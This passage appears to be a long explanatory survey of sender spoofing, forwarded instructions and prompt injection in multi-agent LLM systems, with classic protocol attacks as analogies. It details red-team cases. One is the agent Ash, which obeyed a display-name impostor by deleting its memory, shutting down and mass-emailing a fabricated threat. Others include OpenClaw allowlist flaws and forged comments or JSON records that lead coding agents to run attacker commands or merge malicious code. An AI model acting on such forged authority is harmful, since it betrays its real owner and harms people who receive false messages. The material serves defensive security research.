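# Forged senders and forwarded instructions in multi-agent LLM systems

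## How agents receive messages and how a sender's identity gets lost

An agent is a large language model connected to memory and to tools that let it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, whether they serve one owner or many. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents take instructions in ordinary language, and almost any text they receive can contain an instruction, so it is important for an agent to tell its principal's words from everyone else's. Spoofing means making a message appear to come from someone other than its real sender. A forwarded instruction reaches an agent through another agent rather than directly from its author, and it can do the same damage even if nothing is forged.

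The common protocols for such messages are recent. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in November 2024 Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and data, and in April 2025 Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol for connecting agents to each other. The survey lists agent spoofing among the risks of letting agents from different organisations work together. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, also describes message injection and impersonation as attacks that become possible once there are several agents. In that sample, research on attacks outnumbers research on defences by 3.9 to 1.

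Suppose an agent named Bob keeps a small firm's salary records and has instructions to answer questions from Charlie, the firm's accounting agent. Alice, who works elsewhere, wants to know what the firm pays its staff. If she writes to Bob under her own name, he should refuse. So she needs to make her request look like it came from Charlie, or get Charlie to ask for her.

### From message to text

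A message starts out on a channel, such as email, a chat service or a web address that other software can post to. Slack, the workplace chat service, sends a program each new message as a record with separate fields for the writer's user ID, the text and the room. At this stage the sender's identity is still separate from the text, so a few lines of ordinary code can check the ID against a list.

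The harness, the ordinary software that receives a model's messages, labels them and runs its tool calls, then turns the record into text. Designs differ in how they do this. OpenClaw, a program that connects agents to chat apps, has a harness that puts a sender label in front of each group message and places chat history and details of forwarded messages in blocks marked as untrusted, according to its *Messages* documentation. Anthropic's *Channels reference* says that the harness of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, wraps an outside message in a tag. The harness fills in the tag's source from the configured name of the connecting program, but that program supplies details such as the sender's name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a minimal format for messages between agents, in which each message is a record with a sender field. A short function turns the record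 into a single string, with the sender's name in square brackets above the message's type and content.

The harness also gives each passage a role, which labels it as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model or a tool. Roles matter because developers give instructions different authority depending on their source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which each instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. But there are only a handful of roles, and none can specify a particular agent and its permissions, such as an accounting agent that may ask about salaries. OpenClaw, for instance, puts its untrusted blocks under the user role, which a person's own requests normally carry, and marks them as untrusted only by adding more text.

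Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a template flattens the list of role-labelled messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Special markers show where one speaker stops and another starts. These markers are a convention that the model learns in training. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's. Everything the model reads before it responds, including messages and tool results, forms a single stream called its context.

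Formal accounts of agents make the loss easy to see. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) represents a message between agents as a triple of sender, recipient and text, so that the sender is a component in its own right. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's choice of its next action as

a ~ f(· | p, Tr, M)

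where f is the model, p the user's prompt, Tr the record of actions and observations so far, and M the agent's memory. They also list what a decision about permission depends on, and that list is longer: p, Tr and M, plus the state of the environment, the set of sources that the system has authenticated, and a graph of which source may access what. The last two items do not appear in the expression for f. A model has information about who is authenticated only if somebody has written it into the text, and text is what Alice can write too.

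### Four points at which origin disappears

Alice's best chance to impersonate Charlie may come in the channel, before her message reaches Bob's software. If the channel lets her post under Charlie's name, the record arrives with a false sender, and every later step preserves the error. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID against a list of permitted senders before passing anything to the model, and to use the person's ID rather than the room's. If Alice and Charlie are in the same permitted group chat, a check on the room lets both of them in. The demonstration code on the same page uses a weak check that accepts a header in which the caller states its own name, with a comment that a real connection would check the platform's user ID.

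Even if the channel delivers Alice's true ID, the harness can discard it by printing only a name that Alice chose for herself or by giving her text the role that belongs to Bob's owner. In the bracketed format from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the sender field accepts any string, so the label is only as reliable as the code that filled it in.

A model can also misidentify the sender of a correctly labeled message. Alice might include a line in her message that imitates the harness's label for Charlie. If the harness does not filter it out, the model receives the real label and the imitation in the same stream of text, and has only its training to tell them apart. Models sometimes misidentify the source of text even without an imitated label, as when they mistake a tool's output for their user's words.

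Forwarding can hide who originally made a request. Suppose Alice, writing under her own name, asks Charlie for the salary list and gives a plausible reason, and Charlie asks Bob for it. The channel carries Charlie's true ID, the harness prints Charlie's true name, and Bob's model reads it correctly. No statement in Bob's context is false, yet Alice gets the salaries. A stricter check on Charlie's identity would not prevent this, because Charlie really is the sender. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar case in which one agent builds the details of a tool call from untrusted data, and a second agent executes the call without the context needed to spot the problem. A generative model produced the first version of the paper's threat catalogue and experts then reviewed it, so the catalogue is better evidence that the pattern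 is possible than that it is common.

### Authentication, authorisation and provenance

Authentication establishes who sent a message. Authorisation decides whether that sender may have the requested action done. Provenance is the record of where information or an instruction originally came from. People often confuse the three, partly because the answers coincide in a simple system with one user.

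With three parties, Bob needs separate checks for who sent a message, what the sender may see, and where the request began. Even if Bob has excellent proof that a message is from Charlie, he still needs a rule about what Charlie may see. For example, accounting may need the payroll total but not individual salaries. That rule is useless if Alice can sign herself "Charlie". If Bob checks Charlie's identity and permissions but not where the request began, a request that Alice sent through Charlie still succeeds. Knowing the origin isn't enough either. If a record lists a request as "from Alice, by way of Charlie", Bob still needs a rule for such cases, since the firm may want Charlie to handle some outsiders' questions. And if nobody authenticated Alice's message to Charlie, the record is only a claim that the request came from her.

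When Claude Code needs approval for a tool call, it can send the question to the user's phone with a five-letter code, and the user replies with yes or no and the code. Claude Code drops any reply whose code matches no open question. This check links a reply to a question but does not establish who typed it, so Anthropic tells developers to enable the feature only on a channel that authenticates its senders.

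Siu and colleagues argue that a defence needs all of this at once. Their example is an instruction to delete a certain file, which is routine cleanup when it comes from the user and serves the user's task, but sabotage when the same words come from a web page. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both. Their framework therefore separates the set of authenticated sources, the graph of permissions, and a function that traces each input to its source. They present that function as an ideal that describes what information a defence would need, and do not claim that anyone can compute it perfectly.

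### The confused deputy

The forwarding problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. It also wrote usage statistics to a file there, so staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX as well. One user learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the file, the operating system opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

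Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other people's directories, because users have good reasons to want that. It cannot refuse to write in SYSX, because someone with proper access might ask it to. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one arrived. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. This made it a confused deputy, a component that is induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

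Tymshare's patch was a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before opening a file. The request for the billing file would have failed under the user's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user directs output to a file by giving the program that file's token, and a user with no right to the billing file has no token for it.

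In the salary example, Charlie is in the compiler's position. Alice names what she wants, Charlie supplies the authority, and Bob, like the operating system, checks Charlie's permissions and finds nothing wrong. A capability design would have Charlie pass on Alice's rights along with her question, and she has none. But Charlie would have to know when to do this. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. Charlie's next action comes from a model that takes in Alice's message, the developer's instructions and the firm's own requests as one stream. To choose the right authority, someone has to work out which of those inputs the action came from, and Siu and colleagues point out that this has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

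### Reflection attacks

Cryptographers encountered a related trick in challenge-and-response logins, where a party proves that it holds a secret without sending it. Suppose Bob and Charlie share a key K. Bob sends a random number R, and Charlie returns O(K, R), where O is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Only a holder of K can produce the answer, and using a new R each time prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. In the mutual version, each side challenges the other.

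Mitchell (1989), in *Limitations of Challenge-Response Entity Authentication*, showed how an outsider can pass authentication without knowing K. Bob sends R to Alice, believing she is Charlie. She cannot compute the answer, so she opens a second session with Bob in Charlie's name and sends R back as her own challenge. Bob follows the protocol and returns O(K, R), along with a new random number. Alice copies that answer into the first session, and Bob accepts her as Charlie, who took no part in the exchange. This is a reflection attack, in which the attacker sends a party's own challenge back to it to obtain the answer.

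The attack works because the protocol is symmetric, with Bob's answer to Charlie taking the same form as Charlie's answer to Bob. One repair is to use a separate key for each direction. Another is to include the answering party's name in the calculation, so that Bob expects O(K, R, Charlie) and Alice's attack gets her only O(K, R, Bob). Forbidding simultaneous sessions would also stop her, but Mitchell considers that needlessly restrictive for networked computers. MITRE's *CWE-301*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software flaws, was updated in October 2026 and still recommends different keys or different kinds of challenge for the two sides.

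In *Systematic Design of Two-Party Authentication Protocols* (CRYPTO 1991), Bird, Gopal and colleagues turned the trick into a method. The attacker works out which value it has to send, then looks for another session in which an honest party, serving as an "oracle", would produce that value. They used this method to break a protocol that the standards body ISO was then considering. Their definition of security makes one exception that matters a good deal for agents. An attacker who only relays messages between two honest parties has not broken the protocol, because both parties did take part in the exchange. In their account, the protocol has to authenticate the exchange, not the parties.

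### Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

The best-known case of an honest party unwittingly helping an attacker involves a public-key protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. Anyone can encrypt a message with a party's public key, but only that party can decrypt it. Apart from the steps that fetch keys, the protocol has three messages, each encrypted with the recipient's public key. The initiator sends its name and a nonce, a random number generated for a single run. The responder returns that nonce with a new one, and the initiator sends the new nonce back. Each returned nonce is supposed to prove that the right party opened the previous message.

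Seventeen years later Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that it proves less than that. The attack assumes that Alice can intercept messages and send new ones, but cannot break the encryption or guess a nonce. It begins when Charlie, quite properly, opens a session with Alice. With Charlie's nonce as Nc and Bob's as Nb, it goes like this:

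| Step | From | To | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie | Alice | Nc, "Charlie" | Alice |
| 2 | Alice, posing as Charlie | Bob | Nc, "Charlie" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Charlie, but Alice intercepts it | Nc, Nb | Charlie |
| 4 | Alice | Charlie | the message from step 3, unchanged | Charlie |
| 5 | Charlie | Alice | Nb | Alice |
| 6 | Alice, posing as Charlie | Bob | Nb | Bob |

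Alice cannot read what Bob sends in step 3, so she gets Charlie to read it for her. Nothing looks odd to Charlie, who sent Alice a nonce and received it back with a second one, as the protocol prescribes for a session with Alice. Bob, meanwhile, has completed a session that appears to be with Charlie. Alice now holds both nonces. In designs that reuse them as shared secrets to authenticate later messages, she can keep posing as Charlie for the rest of the session. Lowe observes that if Bob is a bank, she can order a transfer from Charlie's account to her own. This is a relay attack, meaning an attack that passes a request or a reply through an honest party that the target trusts.

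In Lowe's repair, Bob adds only its own name to the message in step 3, next to the two nonces. Alice cannot open the message to change the name, so when she passes it on, Charlie expects "Alice", finds "Bob" and stops. Lowe took this as an instance of Abadi and Needham's rule that a message should include a name when its meaning depends on that party's identity. In 1995 the safety of the repaired protocol was still a conjecture. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, ran both versions through FDR, an automatic checker, which found the attack on the original and verified the repaired version for a small system. Lowe then proved that if the small system is secure, so is one of any size.

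### What carries over to agents

The pattern of these attacks applies well to multi-agent LLM systems. Charlie has something Alice lacks, such as a key, a licence or Bob's trust, and uses it on her behalf as part of normal work. The rule about names also applies, so a request should state who it comes from and who it is for, in a place Alice cannot alter.

The guarantee behind the rule does not carry over to LLM agents. In the repaired protocol, Charlie always compares two names and halts if they differ, but a model that reads a name in its context may not act on it. Lowe's result also covers only parties that send messages in a few fixed forms, and agents can write free text.

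The larger difference is that agents often reword the requests they forward, whereas the attack works only if the message in step 4 reaches Charlie exactly as Bob wrote it. Alice's "could you find out what your people earn, it's for a pay survey" may leave Charlie as "please send the current salary list". Alice's name and her reason are then gone, even though nobody tampered with a message. Alice's cryptographic signature on her original sentence would not match the new one, while Charlie's signature on the new one would be valid. Software outside the model can copy a sender field exactly, but it must still attribute the rewritten sentence to someone.

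The exception that Bird and colleagues made for relays also looks different here. A message that Charlie really sent to Bob counts as successful authentication in a login protocol, but in this case that message is how the firm's salary records leak.

### Prompt injection and how studies count success

Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model does what the text's author wants. Alice can do this without pretending to be anyone, for example by hiding a request in an invoice that Charlie will process. Spoofing makes an injection more persuasive, and a channel that doesn't check senders makes spoofing easy. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reach such a channel can put text in front of the model.

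Researchers disagree about what counts as a prompt injection. One definition, which Siu and colleagues attribute to Liu and coauthors and which several benchmarks have adopted, includes any data input that contains a prompt. Siu and colleagues object that an email from the user may well contain instructions that the agent should follow. On their definition, an indirect injection occurs when an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A direct injection comes from an authorised user whose prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's. Blocking the user's own email would therefore count as a success for a defence under the broad definition, but as a mistake under the narrower one.

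Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, but definitions of an attempt and the goal vary between studies. Suppose Alice sends Charlie 100 requests, Charlie forwards 40 of them to Bob, and Bob releases the salaries in 20 of those cases. The success rate is 20% if a study measures the whole system, 40% if it counts any forwarded request as a success, and 50% if it tests Bob alone, starting from requests that Charlie has already forwarded. If Alice can make ten attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that she succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define attempts and success in the same way.

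## Posing as an agent's owner by changing a display name

A chat service usually assigns each account a permanent ID and lets the user choose a display name. The user can change the display name at any time, and the service often allows a name that someone else already uses. People in a conversation see the display name. If an agent, or the software around it, also relies on the display name to identify its owner, anyone who copies the owner's name can give the agent orders.

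In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe trying this on a working agent in February 2026. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each running around the clock on its own virtual machine. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted shell access, meaning it could run any command on its machine. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and kept administrative control, but non-owners could message it too.

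The agent in this case, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. OpenClaw stores an agent's persona, operating instructions, user profile and memory in text files, and copies several of them into the model's context on every turn. Ash could edit all of these files, so anyone who persuaded it to rewrite them would change its instructions from then on, in every conversation.

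### Two attempts under the same false name

On 10 February a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused, stopped cooperating with that account and replied that such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

The next attempt took place in a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". This time Ash treated the sender as its owner. Shapira and colleagues report that it went by the display name and the tone of the conversation and made no further check. On the impostor's orders, Ash then

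- complied with a request to shut down the system;
- deleted its persistent files, including its memory, its tool configuration, the description of its character and its records of dealings with people;
- changed its own name;
- adopted new instructions that reassigned administrative access.

The attacker needed only the owner's display name and a fresh conversation, not a password or a flaw in Discord. Ash was later recovered, according to the published logs, but until then the attacker controlled both the agent and the files that defined whom it answered to.

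Ash's earlier refusals made no difference in the private channel because the model had no access there to the shared channel's history, where it had flagged the account. In the shared channel, Ash could see that the account now named "Chris" had the same ID as the account it had just turned away. Without an earlier message to compare with, Ash could not tell from the ID alone whose account it was.

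Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which it carries into every channel. They consider this a partial remedy because it works only on platforms with stable IDs, and an agent may use several services at once. The model would also have to compare the IDs itself each time, and in this set-up Ash could edit the file that held the owner's ID. Software that compares IDs before the model runs avoids these last two problems.

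### A forged order sent on under a real name

Natalie Shapira used the same method on 19 February, after the two weeks were over, to find out whether agents pass on judgements about people. Posing as Chris, she told Ash there was an emergency and that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. The claim was made up, and the name is a Hebrew phrase for the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

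Ash sent the warning to its full mailing list and to others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but a temporary suspension there, unrelated to the experiment, prevented it. Within minutes, several study participants were asking Shapira about the message.

The people who received that email were in the same position as Bob in the salary example. The email really came from Ash's account, so it would have passed a check on the sender. The only false identity was in the earlier Discord conversation, where Shapira posed as Chris.

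Two weeks before the broadcast, on 5 February, Shapira had asked Ash to send her an email that appeared to come from her own address, presenting this as a technical challenge. Ash refused, saying that forging a sender is unethical and often illegal, and kept refusing when she explained that the exercise was harmless. Yet Ash later acted on a message whose sender's identity was forged. The model could recognise Shapira's request as forgery from its wording, but nothing in the wording of the message from "Chris" could show whether Chris had written it.

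### How far one takeover can be generalised

Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often an attack works. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them succeeded. The team also ran many variations without documenting every failure, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the published record. Two successes against one agent, Ash, show that the attack is possible and did not depend on a single lucky exchange, but not how often it would work on Ash or whether it would work on an agent with a different model.

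The team also removed restrictions that OpenClaw places on tools by default, and in some cases gave agents administrator rights on their machines. The current version of the paper acknowledges that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to a channel such as Discord, and calls it a "homebrewed" system for many agents and many users. The set-up section of the first version, which Shapira and colleagues posted on 23 February, has no such caveat. A reader of that version could easily have mistaken the experiment for a test of OpenClaw used as its makers intended.

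### Allowlists that matched names

In the experiment, the harness let the message in before a model decided who had sent it. OpenClaw can also check the sender earlier, in ordinary code. Its allowFrom setting holds an allowlist of people whose messages may reach the agent. For a private assistant, an operator lists only one person, and the harness drops everyone else's messages before the model reads them.

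That check had the same mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), published on 16 June in a public database of software flaws, covers the Discord version. Before release 2026.5.7, the check could match a list entry against an account's changeable display name instead of its permanent ID. Anyone with a Discord account could take a name on the list and gain the access meant for its real holder.

VulnCheck, the company that registered the flaw, rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10, or "high", in its advisory *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom*. The score reflects an attack that works over the network, is simple to carry out, needs only an ordinary account and requires no action from the victim. It is based on a serious loss of confidentiality and integrity but no loss of availability. In the laboratory, though, the impostor had Ash shut down and its files deleted,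 so the consequences depend a good deal on what the agent can do.

Some of the affected code did compare permanent IDs when a message arrived, but the problem arose before that check, according to VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, which draws on an analysis by the flaws' discoverer. Suppose the operator of Bob, the agent with the salary records, has typed "Charlie" into the allowlist.

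1. When OpenClaw starts, it looks for an account with the name "Charlie" and stores that account's permanent ID as the trusted one.
2. Alice changes her display name to "Charlie" and waits for the next restart, which any update may bring.
3. At the restart, the lookup finds Alice's account, and OpenClaw stores her ID.
4. Every later message from Alice passes the ID check, because her ID is now on the list.

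After step 4, Alice could change her display name back, because the check no longer uses it. The real Charlie may be locked out, or he may keep his access and not notice that Alice has it too. An operator who inspected the check that runs on each message would see that it correctly compares permanent IDs.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* describes a more direct route in the Slack version of the flaw. OpenClaw compared the display name on an incoming message with the list, so an attacker in the same Slack workspace only had to change their display name to one on the list and message the agent. No restart was needed. The attacker had to know or guess a listed name, but colleagues' names are easy to find in a workplace chat.

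OpenClaw's maintainers had fixed this kind of mistake before. GitHub's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* describes a flaw, fixed in release 2026.2.2, in the connection to Matrix, a chat network of independent servers. The old check accepted display names. It could also ignore the server part of an address, so "alice" on a hostile server could pass for "alice" on a trusted one. The maintainers had also corrected the Telegram connection to reject usernames and require numeric IDs.

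OpenClaw's first repair on Discord was less strict. According to GitHub's February advisory *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026), different names could become identical after the software simplified their spelling, and so match the same entry. The new release used an ID instead wherever it could look one up from the name, and OpenClaw's security audit began to warn operators about entries that used names. The release still accepted those entries for compatibility and left them unchanged in the configuration file. Alice exploits this kind of lookup from name to ID above, so the repair only partly fixes the problem. The more serious Discord flaw became public less than four months later.

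According to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), security engineer Philip Garabandic found the later group of flaws with an AI-driven tool that searched for repeats of mistakes OpenClaw had already fixed. One search found the same error in the connections to Slack, Discord, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service. Each connection had its own code for reading the allowlist, so fixing one had not fixed the others. Corgea, a security company, lists the new Matrix flaw with a score of 8.8, slightly higher than the Discord flaw's.

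SecureLayer7 reports that the eventual fix changed OpenClaw's default on Slack so that the list accepts only permanent IDs. An operator who wants to match names has to turn on a setting called dangerouslyAllowNameMatching. Operators also have to replace the names in their old lists with IDs. Entering an ID is less convenient than typing a colleague's name, which is probably why the software originally accepted names.

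### The objection that OpenClaw is for one trusted user

OpenClaw's maintainers object to experiments that treat their product as a barrier between hostile users. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, one gateway (one running copy of the harness) should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. The maintainers do not support sharing an agent among people who might attack each other, and note that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a copy of the documentation from 26 February, already described this "personal assistant" model.

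In a conference talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, argued that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, and that an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can access. He objected to demonstrations that ignore this advice or widen an agent's privileges, and wanted security test results to include the configuration used. A separate set of notes on the talk, *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw*, lists *Agents of Chaos* as a target of this criticism.

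This is largely fair as a comment on the experiment. If Ash's harness had accepted messages only from Chris's permanent ID, it would have dropped the impostor's private message before it reached the model. The researchers deliberately left out that restriction because they wanted to see what happens when several people can talk to an agent. Their result is much stronger evidence about agents in shared settings than about a locked-down personal assistant.

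The objection does not cover the allowlist flaws. An operator could follow the advice exactly, running one gateway for one person and restricting it with an allowlist, and still let in a stranger who had copied that person's name. The maintainers' order of priorities makes this worse. In the OpenClaw trust model, the operator first decides who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and relies on the model last, assuming that people can manipulate it. Pairing and allowlists control who may talk to the agent, so if they admit the wrong person, the one-user design gives that person the trusted user's authority.

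The maintainers evidently drew a similar line. They close reports as non-vulnerabilities if they assume hostile users on one shared gateway or describe prompt injection that bypasses no other control. But they published and fixed the name-matching flaws. In their advisory on the Discord flaw, which appears in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, they insist that the trusted-operator model stands, but make an exception for cases where someone crosses a separate boundary, such as an allowlist.

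A weaker version of the objection still holds, because it is unclear how many people were at risk. The flaw mattered only to operators who had typed names into their lists, and only where an outsider could reach the agent's channel. According to the advisory, the practical impact depends on both conditions, but it gives no estimate of how common either was. The score of 8.6 measures how bad the Discord flaw is where the conditions hold, not how often they do. Steinberger complained more generally that severity scores leave out how people actually run the software. By the time of the talk, the project had received 1,142 security reports, 99 of them marked critical, and Steinberger thought that many described set-ups hardly anyone uses.

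A corrected allowlist also doesn't help someone who wants to let outsiders talk to an agent but not command it. That also requires authorisation, so the harness would have to attach different permissions to different IDs and block the deletion of Ash's files when anyone but Chris asks for it.

### An account and the person using it

Even a perfect comparison of IDs establishes only which account sent a message, not who was using it. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher named Gabriele emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, from his personal address on 3 February. He claimed to be Andy, their owner, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. He told the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy" until the real one had recovered the accounts.

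Both agents correctly rejected the email at once as social engineering. They relied on Andy's Discord ID and looked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy replied that he was still himself. Shapira and colleagues point out that this reasoning is circular, because a thief who controlled the account would have sent the same reply from the same ID. The agents then treated each other's agreement as further evidence, although both were relying on that one account.

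The study does not show whether the stored ID explains why Doug and Mira succeeded where Ash failed, because it did not vary the differences between the cases one at a time. Doug and Mira also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and faced a cruder approach, an email from an address that was not Andy's. If Gabriele's story had been true, the agents could have confirmed it only by checking outside both email and Discord, such as by phoning Andy.

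## Forged sender names inside emails, issue comments and chat logs

Even if the software compares permanent IDs correctly, the model can attribute a message to the wrong person. For example, Alice could send Bob an email that contains an imitation of a second email, with Charlie's name in the sender field. The software delivers one message from Alice, but Bob's model may interpret it as two messages, the second from Charlie.

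Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft described this kind of attack, which they call agent data injection, in a paper posted on 6 July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026). Choi, one of the researchers, describes it in *Agent Data Injection* as a class of attack in which an agent mistakes attacker-controlled data for trusted data.

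The definition divides what an agent reads into three kinds of text:

- Instructions are what the user and the developer tell the agent to do.
- Trusted data is information that the surrounding software generates and an outsider should not be able to set, such as an email's sender, a commenter's role, the number of a button on a web page or the record of which tools the agent has run.
- Untrusted data is content that an outsider can write, such as the body of an email or a product review.

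Choi's team uses the term "instruction injection" for the familiar kind of prompt injection, in which an agent treats untrusted data as an instruction. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated it in 2025 with a public bug report designed to trick an agent into leaking its user's private code. In agent data injection, the agent continues with its user's task but relies on a false fact because it treats untrusted data as trusted.

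### Why escaping does not stop a forged record

Tools often return their results in JSON, a text format that puts field names and values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. An email might look like this:

`{"from": "Alice", "body": "Charlie said \"yes\" yesterday."}`

The backslashes "escape" the quotation marks around "yes", marking them as part of Alice's text. A parser, a program that reads the format by fixed rules, never treats an escaped quotation mark as the end of a field, so it finds one record with one sender no matter how many quotation marks and braces Alice types.

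A language model uses patterns, not those rules, to infer where one field stops and the next starts, so text that looks enough like a new record can pass for one. Choi's team calls this probabilistic delimiter injection. A delimiter is a character that marks a boundary between fields or records.

Forged JSON records can work even with the wrong punctuation. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forgeries with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 43.3% for curly quotation marks and 38.8% for dollar signs, although neither of those substitutes could end a field in real JSON. Whether the record was complete mattered more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, while loose fields that did not form a valid record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0%. The models seem to respond to the overall shape of a record, so filtering out one particular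 character achieves little.

These rates come from a test of models on their own, without tools. The test had 157 cases, 112 in JSON and 45 in a simplified format for web pages. Most of the JSON came from real GitHub and Google Workspace accounts, with personal details removed, and 72 of the JSON cases concerned GitHub comments, GitHub issues or emails. In each case, the model had to answer a question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar held. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

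| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models correctly answered 81% to 85% of the JSON questions and nearly all of the web-page questions. The web pages were synthetic and all in one format, so the second column is weaker evidence about the web in general. The web-page attack was also easier because real browsing agents do not escape the characters that mark a button, which let the team insert the real characters.

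All six models date from 2025, and the three companies have since released newer ones. Choi's post reports that an attack on Anthropic's browsing agent still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, but gives no success rate.

### A stranger's comment that passes as the maintainer's

GitHub is a site where programmers publish and discuss code. Anyone with an account can comment on an issue, a public thread about a bug or a request. The people who run a project, its maintainers, often post fixes in these threads, but so do strangers. So a developer who asks a coding agent for help with a bug has good reason to tell it to apply only the maintainer's fix.

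Choi's team tested this on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three generally refused to run a command that came from an unknown commenter. The attack gets around that refusal as follows:

1. The attacker posts a comment from an ordinary account. Its text includes an imitation of a second comment, with a maintainer's name and role and advice to install a certain software package.
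2. GitHub stores a single comment and correctly records the attacker as its author.
3. The developer tells the agent to apply the maintainer's fix from that thread.
4. The agent fetches the thread with one of two tools that GitHub supplies, a command-line program and a server for the Model Context Protocol. The result shows the true author, followed by the full text of the comment.
5. The model takes the imitation for a separate comment by the maintainer and proposes the installation command.
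6. The developer approves, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

This still counts as prompt injection under Siu and colleagues' narrower definition, even though the agent stayed on task. The developer asked for a command recommended by a maintainer, and the forged author line made the attacker's command look like a maintainer's recommendation.

Step 6 is supposed to be a safeguard, because all three agents ask by default before they run a command. In the demonstration, Claude Code's dialog showed the installation command and a description saying that the maintainer had suggested the package. The model that had just misread the author wrote that description, so a developer could judge whether the command looked routine but had no independent information about who had recommended it. Ordinary software could supply that information by copying the author's name from GitHub's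 record and displaying it in the dialog next to the command.

A developer who opened the thread in a browser would normally see the trick, but would then be doing some of the work they wanted to delegate. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that GitHub never displays text inside an HTML comment, an invisible note in a web page, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives it. An attacker could put the imitation in such a comment, and the developer wouldn't see it in the browser.

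The team used the same method to forge an agent's record of its own work. They wrote the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, to look like the record of a tool call that had already fetched the code and found a harmless change. When the developer asked the same three agents to review the request and merge it if it looked good, they reviewed the fake change and merged the real one, which contained malicious code. Here the dialog showed only the merge command and the request's number. The team showed that the attacks work on three widely used products but did not report how often they succeed.

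### Emails, chat logs and buttons

Email assistants have the same weakness. The team sent emails to accounts connected to ChatGPT and Claude, with an imitation of a second email in the body. When the user asked who had sent the message, both assistants named the forged sender.

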